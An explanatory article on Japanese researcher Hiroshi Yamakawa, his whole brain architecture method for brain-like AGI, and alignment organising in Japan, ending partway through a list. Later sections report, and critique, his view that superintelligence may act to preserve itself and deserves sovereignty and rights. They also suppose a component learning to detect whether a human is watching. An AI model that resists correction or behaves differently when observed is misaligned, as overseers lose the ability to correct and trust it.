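# Hiroshi Yamakawa: brain-inspired general AI and alignment research in Japan

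## Yamakawa's career and the organisations he helped build in Japan

Hiroshi Yamakawa is a Japanese artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Tokyo. He chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a nonprofit that promotes building AI modelled on the brain, and is a director of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), an association for alignment research. Since the early 2010s he has worked on a method for engineering human-like AI based on brain anatomy. More recently, he has also argued that humanity should prepare to live with AI it cannot control.

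Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the full range of problems a human can, including unfamiliar ones. Even a very strong chess program is not AGI, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive abilities. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

### From physics to an AI laboratory

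As a student in the 1980s, Yamakawa encountered symbolic AI, in which programmers described the world in symbols and tried to build intelligence by manipulating them. He could not accept this approach and took his master's in physics instead. Neural networks changed his mind about AI, and he switched to them in 1989. Around 1990, curious about how people form their values, he started working on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Chris Watkins had introduced Q-learning, now a standard reinforcement learning method, at about the same time. In a 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute (*Full Transcript*), a US nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, Yamakawa recalled that he took about two years to hear of it.

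According to his biography on the forum LessWrong, Yamakawa received his master's in 1989 and a doctorate in engineering in 1992, both from the University of Tokyo. He joined Fujitsu Laboratories in 1992. By 1994 he was working there on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it, but he built only a rudimentary model. Later in the decade he became interested in AI that improves itself. He did not learn until the late 2000s that others had explored the idea long before him.

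Yamakawa next moved to Dwango, the internet company behind the video site Nico Nico Douga. Dwango had been staging matches between computer programs and professional players of shogi, or Japanese chess. Its chairman, Nobuo Kawakami, began thinking about an AI laboratory as he saw the professionals find it increasingly hard to win. Meanwhile, Yamakawa, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and Yuuji Ichisugi of the national institute AIST had started a seminar on what they called whole brain architecture, which first met on 19 December 2013. Kawakami attended in 2014, and Dwango soon offered Yamakawa a job. The Dwango AI Laboratory opened that October, and Yamakawa was a director there until March 2019.

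Dwango treated the laboratory as a long-term investment and did not seek profit from it. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that AGI was then a technical goal and brought in no money. Small teams at the laboratory worked towards AGI, and one project concerned intuitive physics, the naive understanding of how objects behave that a child develops from birth. The laboratory also helped with the General AI Challenge, a competition promoted by the company GoodAI. Yamakawa is now a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Engineering and holds visiting posts elsewhere, including one at the research institute RIKEN.

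### The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

Yamakawa co-founded WBAI in 2015 and became its chairperson. The whole brain architecture approach is to build human-like AGI from software modules divided and connected like the brain's regions. The founders planned for researchers at Dwango's laboratory to develop the technology, while WBAI, a nonprofit, would promote open development by anyone who wanted to join. Yamakawa argued that if many people contribute to one shared design, no single company can easily take ownership of AGI, and it can become a public good. WBAI also adopted an official target of achieving AGI by around 2030, based on the average of estimates from the people involved. In a 2011–12 survey, Yamakawa himself had guessed 2023.

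By 2017 the group had more than 4,300 participants on Facebook. It held a seminar every other month, met in person every two weeks and ran occasional small hackathons. Its members were also building software, including Life in Silico, an environment for training and testing AI, and BriCA, a platform for joining machine-learning modules. WBAI has 33 public code repositories on GitHub, one of them for a hackathon on working memory.

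Some of the seminars had little to do with engineering. In December 2019 Yamakawa suggested on social media that the singularity, the expected moment when AI outgrows human control, might mark the limit of evolution's strategy of decentralised, diverse and locally competing life. The evolutionary linguist Kazuo Okanoya replied that he had reached a similar view, and the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase joined in. The exchange led WBAI to schedule a seminar for 19 March 2020 on the end of biological evolution and the world after the singularity, according to a notice on the Japanese bookmarking site Hatena. Much of Yamakawa's later writing on superintelligence takes up the same subject.

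WBAI's most international activity is an annual Incentive Award for work on brain-inspired AGI. Winners receive a certificate and 50,000 yen (a few hundred US dollars), which recognises their existing research but is too small to have funded it. Matthew Crosby and Benjamin Beyret won in 2020 for virtual environments that test AI on animal intelligence tasks, as Yamakawa noted in *Calling for Applications*. The two winners for 2025 work in France and the United States. Meysam Hashemi fits whole-brain models to individual patients, and Aran Nayebi reverse-engineers natural intelligence using embodied agents, according to Yamakawa (2026), in *[Deadline Extended] WBAI Incentive Award 2026*.

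A newer series, the International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop, is closer to WBAI's own engineering. It is for sharing brain reference architectures, the standard design documents that the group wants developers to build from. Yamakawa announced the first workshop for 16 July 2024, as a three-hour online programme with four talks, a tutorial and a keynote by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya. It produced at least one data paper, in which Yudai Suzuki and co-workers describe part of the hippocampal region; the paper is in the University of Tokyo's *Publications* list for Yamakawa's group. He scheduled the second for 24 February 2025, as part of a hackathon run by a Japanese research programme on behaviour change, as Yamakawa wrote in *[Call for Participation] The 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*. The third was on the November 2025 programme of ICONIP (2025), an international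 conference on neural information processing.

Funding has come from the state, from Dwango and, in very small amounts, from the public. Yamakawa acknowledged a grant from Japan's science ministry and support from Dwango in *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), his main paper on the method. In October 2022 he and two colleagues opened a crowdfunding page with monthly tiers of 330 to 3,300 yen. The page for *2024年5月版WBAI研究開発進捗報告* (Yamakawa, 2024) shows that the crowdfunding closed three years later with seven supporters and 35 progress reports. Seven people on the top tier would have brought in about 23,000 yen a month. One entry, *2025年2月版WBAI研究開発進捗報告(0)* (Yamakawa, 2025), is a notice that he had written no report for February because the project had no supporters. Judging by the Facebook group, far more people have been interested in discussing whole brain architecture than willing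 to pay for it.

### The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

Yamakawa is a former chief editor of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). In 2017 he was planning a series in its journal, starting with the July issue, in which AI specialists would discuss the singularity in technical terms. He hoped this would calm a debate that he thought the media inflamed. He is also a founder of SIG-AGI, the society's special interest group on AGI, and still organises sessions at the society's conference. On 30 May 2025, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) gave the opening talk in a session he had organised with researchers from three other universities.

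The society set up an ethics committee in 2015 with Matsuo at its head. Yamakawa said "we" had established the committee and its guidelines, though he described no role of his own. The first eight articles of *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, from 2017, require JSAI's human members to respect privacy, be fair and be honest about technical limits, among other duties. Article 9 requires AI itself to follow the same rules as the members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society".

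Article 9 makes following the rules a condition for an AI to become a member of society, which is unusual in a professional code. It doesn't specify how to test whether an AI complies or who would judge. It is also in slight tension with Article 5, which makes researchers responsible for keeping AI under control, because an AI that follows the rules as a member of society does so at least partly of its own accord. In his later writing, Yamakawa firmly favours the approach of Article 9.

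### Alignment arrives in Japan

Japanese academics and officials were discussing AI ethics and governance from about 2015, but they paid little attention to alignment. AI Safety Tokyo, a weekly reading group, did not start until January 2023, according to AI Safety 東京's *自己紹介*. Two months later Conjecture, an alignment company, and Araya, the Tokyo firm of the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, held the country's first alignment conference. The announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, set it for 11 and 12 March in Tokyo and listed WBAI among the groups attending. Yamakawa presented "Whole Brain Architecture Approach for AGI development", according to the University of Tokyo list. He saw no conflict between building AGI and controlling it, since he expected a brain-like AGI to be easier for people to live with.

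The conference drew 65 people, 27 of them from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. In a survey afterwards, 91% of respondents said they would recommend it, and nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned something about alignment. The organisers' *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports that Western participants got less out of it, and that some of the audience had trouble with the ideas because of differences in language and basic assumptions. The organisers suspected that Buddhist and Shinto habits of thought lead many people in Japan to expect superintelligence to be conscious and aligned by default. They listed a Slack channel of nearly 150 members and one full-time hire at Araya among the results, but said they could not yet tell whether the event had started anything lasting.

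Japanese work on alignment was limited but distinctive. In a report for SIG-AGI, *Alignment and Human Rights (AI Rights) of Artificial General Intelligence*, Yoshinori Okamoto (2023) suggested that the alignment of one type of AGI would remain incomplete and proposed basic rights for AGI so that it and humans could live in harmony. Okamoto later joined Yamakawa in proposing a research field on coexistence.

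Koichi Takahashi, a RIKEN biologist and AI researcher who was also a co-representative of WBAI, chairs ALIGN. His June 2024 slides, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024), list Kanai as cofounder and Yamakawa, Ippei Fujisawa and Yusuke Hayashi as directors. In them, he complained that Japan gave relatively little attention to long-term risks from AI and that its researchers had only a minor presence in alignment. He called this a missed opportunity for a country with many researchers and the only Asian seat in the G7. The slides give September 2024 as ALIGN's founding date, which must be a mistake, perhaps for 2023, because the group had already helped with a conference in April 2024. Japan's government had established a public AI Safety Institute in February 2024, according to J-AISI (2025).

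By that June ALIGN had about 100 active volunteers on Slack. It had run webinars, study groups on topics such as mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), and a contest with JSAI for scenarios of a future with superintelligence. An introductory alignment course, which Takahashi described as the first in Japanese, was due to start in July. His larger aim, which is hard to measure, was to make alignment a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within eighteen months. The day after ALIGN's founding symposium, a Japanese participant in the LessWrong thread *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan* was pleased that researchers from several fields were now discussing alignment, including extinction risk, mainly in Japanese.

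ALIGN was a partner in Technical AI Safety 2024 (TAIS), a conference that AI Safety Tokyo and the company Noeon Research organised in Tokyo on 5 and 6 April. It had 18 talks and 105 in-person attendees, only a fifth of them native Japanese speakers, according to the organisers' *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*. Yamakawa is not among the speakers they named, and he is not on the agenda of TAIS (2025), a single afternoon on 12 April at which Kanai led one of the two workshops.

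### Organising for coexistence

Yamakawa's own organising turned towards how humans might live with superintelligence. The 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a workshop on post-singularity symbiosis, his name for research on how humans could live well beside AI they cannot control. In January 2026 he was one of eight organisers of an AAAI workshop in Singapore on machine ethics. It brought together researchers who write ethical rules into machines and verify them, and researchers in emergent machine ethics, who study how norms might arise among AIs and humans. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues report 23 submissions and 11 acceptances in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*. No one came to present one accepted paper, so the organisers left it out of the proceedings. Participants heard ten papers and two invited talks, according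 to the *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics*. The preface dates the workshop to 26 January, and the report to 27 January. The workshop is the most solid academic product of his recent organising because it had peer review and published proceedings.

The events in Tokyo were closer to campaigning. In June 2025 Yamakawa published an Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto and invited signatures. The first dialogue event, on 15 July, was for people who had read it with interest and still not signed. Hitoshi Matsubara, a veteran of computer shogi, said there that he had agreed to sign almost by reflex, having grown up with the robot hero Astro Boy. The panel then worked through why others held back. Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* lists the reasons they gave:

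- people who expect AI to overtake humans very quickly find symbiosis unrealistic;
- in Christian cultures, many people resist the idea of AI as an equal;
- employees of AI companies cannot easily contradict an employer that markets AI as a tool;
- and some people are simply afraid.

The first of these is a substantive objection to the manifesto. The other three explain away disagreement without answering it.

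A second event, held a week later, covered an "AI immune system" that would detect and isolate dangerous AI activity. Kazuya Saginawa, chief executive of the data science company Bitgrit, asked how a society of AIs with diverse beliefs should decide what counts as deviant. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa answered that disputes over facts should settle as evidence accumulates. He said disputes over values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist, but nobody at the event proposed what those rules would be.

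On 1 January 2026 ALIGN established the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter as a permanent home for the activity, with Yamakawa as chairperson and at least a dozen councillors from universities and companies. The chapter lists Yamakawa and Bitgrit as the supporters who helped establish it, and Bitgrit's chief executive also sits on the council. In his opening message, Yamakawa invited researchers, volunteers and donors to get in touch and said the chapter would define its mission later. Its news page, Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026), also reports a logo and a relaunched website on 1 March.

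Yamakawa writes much of this work in Japanese. He wrote a 41-page chapter on whole brain architecture for a University of Tokyo Press series on cognitive science. He argued for human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* (2024), written for a Niigata university's anniversary issue. He also published seven essays in English between January 2024 and August 2025 on LessWrong, where many alignment researchers write. They received five comments in total.

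## How the whole brain architecture approach designs a general AI

### The design-space argument

Yamakawa's case for copying the brain starts from the difficulty of finding a design for AGI. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, published in *Neural Networks*, he reasoned that no single theory covers all of intelligence, so an AGI will have to combine many computational mechanisms. Engineers could choose and connect those mechanisms in a vast number of ways, which he called the design space. He thought that tuning a system for one limited problem after another was unlikely to produce a design that copes with unfamiliar ones. A computer could search the design space automatically, but in 2021 he thought the necessary computing power was out of reach.

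Brains could shorten the search for a general AI design because they are already generally intelligent. Yamakawa's central hypothesis is that machine-learning modules with well-defined functions can reproduce what the brain does if developers connect them the way brain regions are connected. If he is right, developers can concentrate on designs close to the brain's and ignore the rest. He presented a brain-like architecture as a milestone that researchers could agree on, not as a requirement for AGI, and accepted that machine intelligence need not obey biological limits.

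A working example shortens a search only if people know which of its features matter. The human brain comes with a body, a long childhood and a particular chemistry, and Yamakawa is betting that its pattern of connections accounts for most of its intelligence. His premise about the size of the search also looks weaker now that large language models have achieved so much with one general design and enough training.

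Yamakawa considered simulating the brain's physical processes directly. He thought this would probably work with enough knowledge, but neuroscientists cannot yet record the activity of a whole brain in sufficient detail. Even with a complete recording, engineers would find it hard to work out what each process is for. The drawback of cognitive architectures in the older symbolic tradition, such as SOAR and ACT-R, is that researchers have to devise every mechanism themselves.

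### Choosing the level of detail

Yamakawa chose to copy the brain at an intermediate level of detail, which neuroscientists call mesoscopic. His smallest unit is the uniform circuit, a population of neurons of nearly the same type in the same brain region. A plan that covered only large organs, such as the hippocampus and the cerebellum, would give a programmer too little detail, while one that included the metabolism inside each neuron would be complicated to design and take a lot of computation to run.

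He chose this unit because of how software components exchange data. When one component sends a value to another, both have to treat it as the same kind of thing, such as a speed or a position. A receiving neuron identifies the sending neuron's type biochemically, through contact with the tip of the sender's axon, and can't distinguish between two senders of the same type. Yamakawa therefore treats the whole population as the source of one signal, which a program can store as one variable, usually a list of numbers.

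This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. In some well-studied regions, the variables in computational models do match uniform circuits. But the medial entorhinal cortex, which exchanges signals with the hippocampus, may not fit the hypothesis. *Identifying Core Regions for Path Integration on Medial Entorhinal Cortex* (Fukawa, Aizawa and colleagues, 2020), a survey Yamakawa co-wrote, reports that about 40% of the region's stellate cells and 18% of its pyramidal cells are grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. If the other cells of each type carry different information, a cell type doesn't correspond neatly to one kind of signal.

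### The brain reference architecture

The neuroscience literature is enormous, and few people both understand it and write software, so Yamakawa divides the work. People who know neuroscience write the brain reference architecture (BRA), which pairs a map of brain circuits with a hypothesis about what each circuit computes. Programmers then build software from the BRA without having to read the neuroscience.

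The anatomical half of a BRA is the brain information flow (BIF), a directed graph whose nodes are circuits and whose arrows are bundles of axons. An entry for a uniform circuit can give its neurotransmitter, its cell count and whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The information in the BIF doesn't depend on a particular task. The functional half is the hypothetical component diagram (HCD), a software diagram that assigns a computation to each circuit. Every arrow between components has to match an anatomical connection. The diagrams are hypotheses, and Yamakawa allows several contradictory ones for the same circuit.

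His worked example is the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help an animal select actions. Many neuroscientists think they carry out a form of reinforcement learning. One node in the BIF is part of the striatum, and the matching component in the HCD is an "action value calculator", which estimates how good each available action is. Another node is the substantia nigra pars compacta, a group of cells that release dopamine. Its matching component calculates the prediction error, the difference between expected and actual reward. The arrow labelled "dopamine" in the BIF is labelled "TD error" (for temporal difference) in the HCD.

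The standard formula for this error is

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward the system predicted from its previous state, and V(s′) is what it predicts from its new state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If r = 1, γ = 0.9, V(s′) = 0.5 and V(s) = 0.8, the error is 1 + 0.45 − 0.8 = 0.65. Because the result was better than predicted, the system raises its estimate for the previous state and becomes more likely to repeat the action. Without the reward, r would be 0 and the error −0.35, so the system would lower its estimate and become less likely to repeat the action. A programmer can implement this calculation from the diagram without knowing about the substantia nigra.

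### Working out functions from anatomy

The basal ganglia are an easy case because researchers already had a good account of what they compute, but no such account exists for most of the brain. Neuroscientists usually identify a circuit's function by finding activity that tracks something in the outside world, such as place cells firing when an animal is at one location. This method works best near the senses and muscles. Deeper in the brain, signals mix many kinds of information and are hard to interpret.

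Anatomical data, by contrast, cover nearly the whole brain, at least in rodents. Yamakawa's Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID) method uses anatomy to limit the guesses about function:

1. The designer surveys a region's anatomy and records it as a BIF. Alongside this, the designer fixes the region's boundary and its overall function, and confirms that at least one component diagram could turn its inputs into its outputs.
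2. The designer breaks the overall function into smaller ones in as many ways as possible, matching them to the circuits and connections. Each version is a candidate HCD.
3. The designer rejects candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development, and assigns the functions in the remaining ones to the circuits.

This works only if the region is fairly large. According to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023), the anatomy of a small region with simple wiring rules out very little because it is compatible with so many functions. The guide also tells designers to be suspicious if only one candidate is left, since they may not have thought of enough alternatives.

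In practice, the anatomical constraint is looser than the method's name implies. Designers who cannot find a suitable uniform circuit in the database may define a temporary one, often labeled "makeshift". *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (Yamakawa, 2022) also allows them to describe a connection between two small circuits when the literature shows only a connection between the larger circuits that contain them. These allowances are reasonable because the data are so incomplete, but each lets the designer's idea of the function influence the anatomy it is supposed to be tested against.

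### From diagrams to a complete system

Several learning components are hard to control when they run together, because each tends to behave a little differently from its design. Yamakawa recommends first getting the whole system running with stubs, simple rule-based stand-ins that do not learn. Developers then gradually replace the stubs with machine-learning components.

The resulting program still handles only the task its diagram describes, so developers have to merge programs built for different tasks. If two teams' programs both include a component for the same brain circuit, the teams know to combine those components. They can keep whichever version is more faithful to the brain, or write a new one with the strengths of both. This merging was still a plan in 2021, but generality would have to come largely from it, because it is what lets knowledge from one task help with another.

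Yamakawa checks biological plausibility in two stages. An adequacy review compares the BRA with the neuroscience, and a fidelity evaluation compares the software with the BRA. He lists four measures of fidelity:

- structural similarity, or how well the software's structure matches the BIF;
- functional similarity, or how well a component behaves as the HCD specifies;
- activity reproducibility, or how well a component reproduces features of real neural activity, such as its timing;
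- and performance, or how well the whole system does its job.

Of the four measures, activity reproducibility reveals the most about the brain because it compares the software with biological data. Software built from a BRA will tend to score well on structure whether or not the BRA is right. A component can match its HCD perfectly even when the HCD is wrong, and software can perform well without resembling a brain. Yamakawa also suggests disabling part of a program and checking whether it fails in the same way as a patient with a similar brain injury.

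His roadmap has four milestones. The first is a BIF for almost the whole brain, the second is HCDs with the same coverage, and the third is integrated software. At the fourth, researchers run the software in a virtual environment and look for AGI designs, updating the constraints as neuroscience advances. The April 2024 revision of WBAI's guide describes WholeBIF, a whole-brain anatomical dataset, as complete, which roughly meets the first milestone. *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development* (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer plan for the remaining work.

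### What the researchers have built and tested

The project's general-purpose tools, BriCA and Life in Silico, are working software. BriCA, first presented in 2015, allows for brain regions working asynchronously, and Life in Silico uses a game engine to give virtual agents a realistic 3D world. These tools are useful for building a brain-like AGI but are not evidence that the approach will produce one.

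The first HCD from the SCID method concerned path integration, an animal's ability to track its position from its own movements. Fukawa and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, drew a circuit diagram of the hippocampus and its surroundings, and looked for cells with the inputs and outputs that path integration requires. They concluded that it takes place in either the layer II stellate cells or the layer III pyramidal cells of the medial entorhinal cortex, but they did not test this hypothesis in simulation.

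Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021) produced a more detailed design in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*. A probabilistic generative model is a statistical model of how hidden causes, such as a robot's true position, produce the data its sensors receive. The arrows in a diagram of such a model cannot form loops, but brain circuits contain many loops, so the researchers treated a returning signal as arriving at the next time step. They also assigned every connection either to prediction or to inference, which works backwards from data to causes. In the neocortex, they assigned inference to the pathways leading inwards from the senses and prediction to those leading back.

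That rule was not enough to determine the connections inside the hippocampus, so the researchers based them on SLAM, an established robotics technique for building a map while tracking a robot's position on it. They argued that the design was feasible because SLAM already works, "without any new implementations or simulations". That is a fair argument for feasibility, but the design is weak evidence for SCID because some of its functional structure came from robotics.

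*A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) proposes the most ambitious design, in which every region of the brain is built as a probabilistic generative model. A framework called Neuro-SERKET joins the modules by letting them exchange probabilities about variables they share, even when they learn by different methods. A prototype runs on a real robot, which learned words and actions together. But its builders followed an older scheme by Kenji Doya, in which the cortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum each specialise in a different kind of learning, and did not use a BRA. The team called the work "preliminary" and said that existing systems covered very few brain functions.

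The best test so far is a simulation of the hippocampus. In *Hippocampal formation-inspired global self-localization* (2024), Nakashima, Otake and colleagues, including Yamakawa, applied BRA-driven development to the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which a robot must work out where it is after someone suddenly moves it. Their Model 1 represents three parts of the hippocampus with a single variable. Model 2 is closer to the anatomy and gives one of those parts, CA1, its own variable. They trained both models in two simulated homes, on data without kidnappings, and compared them with two standard localisation methods.

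Over four kidnapping scenarios with 20 trials each, Model 2 recovered its position in 69 of 80 trials, compared with nine for Model 1 and 14 for the better of the standard methods. In the 14 scenarios without a kidnapping, each hippocampal model had the lowest error in five and a standard method had the lowest in four. Nakashima and colleagues also found that some units in Model 2's other hippocampal variable did not respond to location. They took this to match the sparse activity that neuroscientists see in CA3, another of the three parts.

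Anatomy may not fully explain the large gap in the kidnapping trials. Model 2 could estimate its position directly from the current camera image, while the standard methods relied on laser and movement data. Model 1 also had a camera, but it predicted its next position from its previous one, so a wrong estimate tended to persist. The researchers did not test a model that used the camera as Model 2 did but was not arranged like the hippocampus. They also supplied the map in advance, and neither model chose any actions. The experiment shows that a BRA can lead to useful robotics software, but not whether the same engineers would have done as well without one.

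Later work has mostly added designs and data. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, proposed a framework for turning a BRA into tested software. Developers could model each uniform circuit with either realistic spiking neurons or a more abstract network that needs less computation. BITS would then test performance, structure, neural activity and the effects of simulated brain damage. The abstract gives no test results.

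Another group of collaborators combined the BRAs for the hippocampus and the amygdala, a region involved in fear. They merged design data, which is an earlier and easier step than merging running programs. In *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*, Taniguchi (2025) suggests that a future robot built from the combined data might avoid places where something bad had happened to it.

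### Limits and objections

Yamakawa admits that nothing guarantees an HCD is true. He guards against errors by reviewing the data before registering them and keeping rival diagrams until evidence rules them out. Some of the review is automatic. A program flags projections that lack anatomical support, and a language model assesses the written explanations of how components achieve their functions. These checks can catch an incoherent design, but they could still miss a coherent one that is wrong about the brain.

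Keeping rival diagrams also works against the original purpose of narrowing the search. If designers divide the brain into 20 regions and keep three plausible diagrams for each, they have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible whole-brain designs. Many of these would fail because the diagrams for neighbouring regions assign incompatible meanings to the signals between them, and Yamakawa is relying on such conflicts to reduce the number. He argues that discarding rivals too early could exclude the right answer. Whether the search shrinks enough depends on how often combining regions eliminates candidates, which researchers have only begun to find out through the work on the hippocampus and amygdala.

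The anatomical data have a different weakness because they combine several species, which is why Yamakawa calls them "chimeric." The neocortex data are mainly human, while much of the rest comes from rodents and other primates. He argues that the overall arrangement is similar enough across species to be useful, and WBAI's guide describes the combined map as a hypothesis about human anatomy. Fukawa and colleagues left out a review comparing the rodent and primate hippocampus because they were concentrating on rodents. That was a sensible way to limit a survey, but differences between the two matter if the aim is human-like intelligence.

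Yamakawa also concedes that something may still be missing once every part appears to work together, and he expects the gap to become apparent then. This is optimistic, because if a program with hundreds of components failed to show general intelligence, the cause could be a wrong function, a rodent connection that humans lack, poor training or something missing from the plan. Testing regions separately would help, but it would not reveal problems that arise only when they interact.

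Research by other groups gives the approach partial support. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers replaced the random wiring of an artificial network with connections from macaque, marmoset and human brains, then tested it on memory tasks. Other researchers built whole-brain anatomy into networks that learn. The results suggest that anatomy can usefully constrain a learning network, and that training on tasks also helps make it competent. Yamakawa's method covers how to arrange components in much more detail than how to train the finished system. He acknowledges that his diagrams mainly describe structure, while people will judge an AGI by its behaviour.

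Taniguchi, one of Yamakawa's collaborators, raised practical doubts in his November 2025 slides. He listed scaling as an open problem and linking the robot prototype to BRA-driven development as a next step. He also asked whether a brain architecture is enough for human-like intelligence without a human-like body. Yamakawa's 2021 roadmap ends in a virtual environment, but the whole-brain paper he co-wrote that year argues that a human-like AI should have a body and demonstrate its abilities in the real world.

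## Whether a brain-like AI would be safer, and what large language models change

Yamakawa makes three arguments for the safety of a brain-like AGI. People could interpret it because its parts match known brain functions, it would understand people because it would think as they do, and it could be an openly shared public good. Each of these could be true without the others, since an AI could be easy to inspect but hostile, or friendly but owned by one company.

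### Can people interpret it?

Interpretability was the last of the three to become a safety argument. In his 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa liked that developers could still break a brain-based design into parts, but he considered this an aid to engineering. By 2024 he was promoting brain-like systems for their "intrinsic high interpretability and human compatibility", as he put it when he announced the first international workshop.

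Yamakawa gives the reasoning in a one-page paper for the Niigata university, also from 2024. The computations of a brain-like AGI would correspond to activity in the nervous system, so people could interpret its cognitive states, including pain and empathy. He calls this "brain-based interpretability" and says it would also help with ordinary alignment. He also co-wrote an article on the subject, *Brain-morphic Cognitive Model for Enhancing Interpretability and Achieving Trustworthy Agents*, with Tawatsuji, Omori and colleagues for JSAI's journal.

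If a household robot refuses to enter a room while the component modelled on the amygdala is highly active, its engineers have reason to suspect something like fear, and they know where to look next. With a large language model, they would first have to find out which of its billions of numbers affect the behaviour.

The engineers assume that the component computes what the design assigned to it and that the design is right about the amygdala. They need only the first assumption to debug the robot. To conclude that the robot is in a state like human fear, they need both, and Yamakawa accepts that nothing guarantees the second.

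Learning can undermine the first assumption, because training adjusts a component to improve the system's results, even if the component then no longer matches its label. A component meant to predict reward could also start to carry information about whether a human is watching, if that helped the system score well. Yamakawa described a more general form of this problem in *The whole brain architecture approach*, where he wrote that software tends to move away from the real brain during development. His answer is to keep measuring how closely the software matches the brain, including by simulating brain damage, as he and colleagues proposed in 2025. Disabling a component can show that a function depends on it, but not that the component does nothing else.

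Even correct labels for the kind of work each component does wouldn't show what plan a component is working on. Neuroscientists know a good deal about what human brain regions do, but they still can't reliably tell from a scan what a person intends. Software is easier to study because engineers can record every signal and repeat an experiment exactly, but they would still need more than labels to identify a plan.

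Yamakawa now treats interpretability as needing more research. Yamakawa (2025), in *[CFP] Invitation to Submit*, invited papers on interpretability, ethical alignment and safety for a conference session called "Toward Safe Brain-Inspired AI".

### Would it understand people, and would that help?

In 2017 Yamakawa thought it would be easier for developers to give a brain-like AI the same behaviour and sense of values as humans. He thought even a superintelligence would be comparatively easy to talk to if its designers had modelled its thinking on a person's. His example was an AI that looks after children and so has to understand what a child feels. He considered this equivalent to value alignment.

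An AI that understood human feelings would not necessarily be safe, because a con artist also understands what the victim feels. Human brains produce deceit and war as well as childcare. Yamakawa came close to making this objection in an interview, when he said that people tend to rank their own country above humanity, and humans above other intelligent beings. He was discussing Japan's technology strategy and did not apply the point to AI, but an AI with the same habit might well put other AIs ahead of humans.

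Anatomy also doesn't determine a person's values, since people with much the same brain layout grow up wanting very different things. Yamakawa told the interviewers that an AI will not grow as a human does unless it learns to understand the physical world as a child does. If the same is true of values, much of the compatibility would have to come from upbringing, which a brain reference architecture does not cover.

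A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Human motives are at least familiar, and people have long experience of managing them through law, reputation and bargaining. But those methods work because no individual is vastly more capable than everyone else, and a brain-like superintelligence would be.

Large language models have also weakened the argument that a brain-like AI would be easier for people to communicate with. They learned from human writing, and people talk to them in ordinary language, although their design is not based on brain anatomy. Any advantage a brain-like AI has in communication would therefore have to come from sharing human motives or experiences.

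### Can it belong to everyone?

The public-good claim depends on open collaboration, which Yamakawa expected to keep any one company from owning AGI. It also depends on the approach producing the first AGI, which in 2017 he thought was possible. But a company can take an open design, train the finished system on its own computers and keep the result. And if companies reach AGI first by another route, an open brain-like system does not stop them from owning theirs.

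A more serious difficulty is that publishing a complete AGI design would increase the number of decision-makers who could destroy humanity. Yamakawa himself told the Future of Life Institute that growth in this number was the greatest danger. He imagined people in a small room full of bombs. Ten of them could watch and trust one another, but nobody could extend that trust to ten billion.

Yamakawa also proposed ways to restrain AI. In 2017 he suggested a kill switch for AI that runs on networks, and he predicted that AIs would monitor other AIs and that international bodies would exercise control. The "AI immune system" he presented in July 2025 develops the same idea. Openness is safe only if measures like these work, and none of them depends on copying the brain.

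### Mutual alignment and the mediator

The Niigata paper proposes a new use for brain-like AGI. Yamakawa expects autonomous AGI and superintelligence to appear soon in various forms, and he thinks humans will struggle to control them. A superintelligence may act to preserve itself and may "feel" pain or discomfort, by which he means that it responds cognitively to its circumstances. He argues that if such AIs appear, people who oppose discrimination should, for consistency, recognise them as a new species with sovereignty and dignity.

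This moral argument has a gap, because a system can respond to damage without feeling anything, so a cognitive response alone does not show that it can suffer. Yamakawa's practical argument does not depend on whether AI can suffer. He thinks alignment research is limited because it treats superintelligence as a tool to control, and that a more realistic way to reduce the risk of extinction is for humans to recognise superintelligence as a bearer of rights and build good relations with it as equals. Under "mutual alignment", each side would adjust to the other while respecting its sovereignty. He recommends only keeping this approach in view. The paper gives no reason why a superintelligence would accept terms that humans could not enforce, which is also a problem for his wider programme of post-singularity symbiosis.

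The two sides would also have trouble understanding each other. Yamakawa therefore proposes a brain-like AGI as a go-between, because it could think like a human at close to the speed of a superintelligence. He suggests five roles for it:

- as an explainer, it would be a simulator that other superintelligences could use to understand human thought and behaviour;
- as a messenger, it would tell humans how those superintelligences think and what they have decided among themselves;
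- as a preserver, it would carry on human culture, helped by human-like values and a body that might be virtual;
- as a successor, it would be humanity's descendant, and humans would support its survival and growth;
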